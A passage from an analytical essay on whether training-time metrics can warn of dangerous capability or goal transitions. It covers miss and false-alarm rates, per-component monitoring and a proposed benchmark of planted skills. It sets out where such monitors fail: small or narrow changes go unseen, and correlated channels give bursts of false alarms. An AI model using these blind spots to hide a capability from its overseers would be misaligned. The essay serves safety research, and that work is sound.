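These results qualify the survey's conclusion, because they show that researchers can forecast a capability in small networks when they already know the capability and its precursor. They don't show that anyone can forecast a capability or goal that nobody has thought to look for.

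### Why the existing cases don't give a miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, researchers need a list of transitions compiled without the metric. For the reasons given earlier, the stages of the two-layer language model, the POLCA clusters and the crosscoder features do not meet this requirement. The toy model of superposition has an independent list, but a perfect score there is weak evidence about language models.

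A perfect score on a short list leaves room for a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is $m$, a metric catches all of $n$ independent transitions with probability $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence is therefore

$$m=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five transitions this is 45%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 transitions without a miss, or 93 if the metric misses one.

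The transitions also have to be independent and varied. Howe's 30 runs all repeat the same transition, so their 9.5% upper bound on the precursor alarm's miss rate applies only to induction in that setup. Several transitions in the same network may not be independent, because a poorly tuned sampler or widely spaced checkpoints could make the metric miss all of them.

### What silence is worth

Developers might want to treat a quiet metric as evidence that nothing dangerous has developed. How much it tells them depends on the miss rate $m$, the false-alarm rate $f$, and the probability $\pi$ of a dangerous transition before anyone looks at the metric. By Bayes' rule, the probability after silence is

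$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

As an example, the table uses a 10% chance that a dangerous transition occurs in a given stretch of training and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Miss rate | Probability of a dangerous transition after silence | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 64.0% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 67.9% |

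If a transition has a 10% chance of occurring and a metric's false alarm rate is 5%, a miss rate of 90% means that the absence of an alarm lowers that chance only to 9.5%. With a miss rate of 20%, the chance falls to 2.3%. A metric with a miss rate of 95% gives no information, because it raises an alarm 5% of the time whether or not there is a transition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reaches a similar conclusion about the loss curve, which is that most transitions are too small to change its slope visibly, so a steady slope isn't evidence that no transition occurred.

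Reducing an alarm's miss rate from 20% to 5% hardly changes the probability of the event it is meant to predict when the alarm sounds, but cuts that probability by about three quarters when it doesn't. Developers who want to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety therefore need a much lower miss rate than those who only want a reason to run more tests.

If a whole-model metric shows no sign of a transition, checking it at more checkpoints doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence that none occurred. A later reading might reveal a transition that random noise hid, but if the skill affects too few tokens to move the average, every reading will miss it, and a hundred readings provide little more evidence than one.

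Even a fairly low miss rate leaves a substantial risk of missing at least one dangerous transition when there are several. If a metric has a 20% miss rate and its misses are independent, it would catch all of 10 transitions only about 11% of the time.

### The price of watching every component

Monitoring each component separately should reduce the miss rate for changes that affect only a few of them. Suppose each of the bracket study's 144 components provides a channel of readings with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a transition raises one channel by 5. The noise in the sum of all channels has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{144}=12$, so the transition shifts the sum by only $5/12\approx0.42$ standard deviations. Among the separate channels, the largest reading due to noise alone is typically no higher than about $\sqrt{2\ln144}\approx3.15$, so the raised channel stands out.

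A threshold of 3.15 would still give a false alarm at about 11% of checkpoints. Keeping false alarms to 1% of checkpoints requires a threshold of 3.81 standard deviations for the largest channel and 2.33 for the sum. The table shows how often each rule would then detect three kinds of change at a single checkpoint.

| Change | Detected in the sum | Detected in the largest channel |
|---|---|---|
| One channel rises by 5 standard deviations | 3% | 88% |
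| Twelve channels rise by 2 | 37% | 35% |
| All 144 channels rise by 0.4 | 99% | 5% |

Finer monitoring can miss a broad change that the whole-model metric would catch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition in the whole network. Someone checking the heads one at a time might have seen only slow change.

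False alarms also accumulate over a training run. Measuring 144 components at 154 checkpoints gives 22,176 readings, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per reading would produce about 222 false alarms. If the run also contained 10 real transitions and the monitor caught them all, only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

A higher threshold produces fewer alarms but misses more of the smaller changes. Researchers would have to set the threshold at about 3.92 to expect only one false alarm in the whole run. A change of 5 standard deviations in one channel would still exceed that threshold 86% of the time, but a change of 3 would exceed it only 18% of the time, compared with 75% at the lower threshold.

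Statisticians have studied this trade-off for networks of sensors. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, consider a change that affects an unknown few of many data streams. They warn that simply adding up the evidence from every stream includes noise from the unaffected ones and can delay detection. Their alternative is to assume that a fraction $p_0$ of the streams has changed and calculate

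$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\!\Big(1-p_0+p_0\,e^{(U_n^+)^2/2}\Big).$$

Here $U_n$ is the evidence for a rise in stream $n$, in standard deviations, and $U_n^+$ is the same value with negatives set to zero. If $p_0$ is 1%, a stream with $U_n=1$ adds only 0.006 to the total, while one with $U_n=3$ adds 0.64 and one with $U_n=5$ adds 7.9. Weak readings therefore add almost nothing, but several moderately strong ones can still add up. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) describes simulations in which adding up running evidence from every sensor worked better than separate alarms unless the change affected very few sensors.

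Xie and Siegmund also accumulate evidence over time. If a stream rises permanently by 1 standard deviation, the evidence after 25 readings is $\sqrt{25}=5$. A small change in one component can become detectable this way, but waiting for more readings shortens the warning. With Pythia's usual spacing of 1,000 steps between checkpoints, 25 readings cover 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens.

Their formulas assume that the streams are independent and steady before the change, and a network in training satisfies neither assumption. For example, the Fisher traces of Pythia-1B's components largely rose and fell together. At a fixed false-alarm rate per reading, the average number of false alarms would still be about 222, but shared trends make them come in bursts. One disturbance could set off dozens of channels, and researchers who counted each alarm as a separate confirmation would overestimate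 the evidence.

Subtracting the shared trend would make changes in individual components easier to detect. If the trend accounted for 91% of every channel's variance, as the bracket study's correlations suggest, removing it would reduce each channel's standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.09}=0.3$ of its original value. A change confined to one component would then be about 3.3 times as large relative to the remaining variation. But the subtraction would also remove any real change that affected all the components equally.

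Instead of treating each reading as an alarm, researchers can also check whether more readings pass a threshold than chance would produce. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) measured how well recent weight changes predict later ones in many small groups of weights. They shuffled the data to find a threshold that about 5% of groups would pass by chance, then checked whether more than 5% did.

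In Pythia-70M, the excess had largely disappeared by step 20,000 when the researchers grouped certain attention weights by head. When they grouped the same weights by row and used a fixed threshold, predictable groups appeared only later in training. Neither the loss curve alone nor any single way of grouping the weights showed when these changes happened. Each measurement also used weights from the next five checkpoints, a delay of 5,000 steps, and the researchers describe their measurements as retrospective or delayed.

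### Whether a metric with many misses can still help

A metric that misses most transitions can still prompt useful tests when it raises an alarm. Whether testing after alarms is better than testing at random times depends on both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose, as before, that each stretch of training has a 10% probability of containing a dangerous transition and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. With a miss rate of 90%, testing after every alarm would cover 5.5% of stretches and catch 10% of the dangerous transitions. The same number of tests at random times would catch 5.5%, assuming that a test always finds a transition in the stretch it covers. With a miss rate of 20%, testing after every alarm would cover 12.5% of stretches and catch 80% of the dangerous transitions.

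However, this comparison favours the metric, because most capabilities last. If a network learns to do something dangerous between two scheduled tests, the next test can still reveal it, so an alarm saves at most the time until that test. The misalignment monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested rarely gave advance notice, and never more than 20 steps. But all five of its false alarms came before the run first became dangerous, so some may have been early signs of that danger, even though they were wrong about the current checkpoint.

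The tests also have to measure the right behaviour, but an alarm from a whole-model metric does not show what has changed. If the tests found nothing, developers would have to decide whether the alarm was false or the tests were inadequate.

Whether misses are tolerable also depends on how much harm they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research on forecasting which training texts a model will memorize. In that setting, a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm means only discarding a trial run that took little compute. The researchers therefore argue for catching as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The same argument applies to dangerous capabilities if the burden of extra tests is small compared with the harm from missing a capability.

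Another defence is that large changes may matter most, so a metric that misses thousands of minor skills could still catch the important ones. This makes the ordinary miss rate the wrong number to use. If transition $i$ would cause harm $h_i$ and the metric misses it with probability $m_i$, the relevant figure is the harm-weighted miss rate,

$$m_h=\frac{\sum_i h_im_i}{\sum_i h_i}.$$

In the earlier worked example, only 83 of 10,000 skills left a readable step in the loss. If those 83 accounted for half the possible harm, the harm-weighted miss rate would be about 50%. If harm were unrelated to step size, the rate would remain above 99%.

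There is some reason to expect large changes to be important. The emergence of in-context learning affects predictions on many kinds of text, and researchers detected it early because its effects are so broad. One proponent of developmental interpretability expects researchers to find transitions of this size first and smaller ones as their methods improve, but acknowledges that the approach could fail if every transition that matters for alignment is small and takes a lot of computing power to study.

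The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a harmful shift in alignment can be a tiny part of the change in a model's answers. The average loss weights examples by how common they are in training, not by how much damage a wrong answer could do after deployment.

### A benchmark with planted transitions

Researchers could measure miss rates directly by adding artificial skills to a network's training data. Howe has done something close to this for induction, including runs in which the network can't learn it. A broader benchmark would mix ordinary text with several hundred small tasks, each with its own rule, at frequencies from one token in 100 to one in 100,000. Researchers could introduce some tasks partway through training and time others to overlap. They could also withdraw the data for one task as another begins, so that gains and losses might cancel.

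To find when each transition happened, researchers would measure the loss on new examples of that task at closely spaced checkpoints. They would need to define a transition in advance by an absolute level and a minimum speed of change. Howe initially defined an event as reaching half of a run's highest score, but a single late outlier made that definition unreliable. Ablation could then confirm whether the network had formed a new mechanism, without relying on the metric under test.

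Measuring false alarms also requires control runs. For each planted skill, the organisers could train a matching network on the same questions with random answers, so that the text looks similar but there is no rule to learn. They should also include misleading cases like Howe's, where a supposed precursor is useful for something else.

The monitoring teams should fix their thresholds before they see the test runs, and only the organisers should know the schedule of planted skills. The test runs should also use different optimizers and learning rates. In Howe's grokking experiments, the monitor that best controlled false alarms gave 10,400 steps' notice under familiar conditions, but its performance collapsed when Howe changed how the networks were trained.

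A fair comparison would allow every metric the same number of false alarms per run, since a monitor with 144 channels could otherwise catch more transitions by raising more alarms. Each alarm should count for only one transition, so that a single bump in the LLC isn't counted as detecting three skills learned at once. The results should show, separately for common and rare skills, the miss rate, the lead time and whether the team could identify the skill.

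Estimating a miss rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 independent transitions. Doing this for each of five frequency bands takes about 480. The organisers should spread these across many networks, because transitions in the same run may not be independent. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% per run would take at least 59 control runs without an alarm.

The benchmark's organisers should keep some planted skills secret from the monitoring teams until after scoring. Data-refined LLCs and trained detectors work best when someone can supply examples of the skill, so their results on announced skills would be weak evidence of how well they detect unexpected ones. Even the unannounced skills would have clear rules and correct answers, which a new goal might lack. The benchmark also couldn't measure how often dangerous capabilities or goals develop through transitions,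 because its organisers would have chosen skills that networks learn suddenly.
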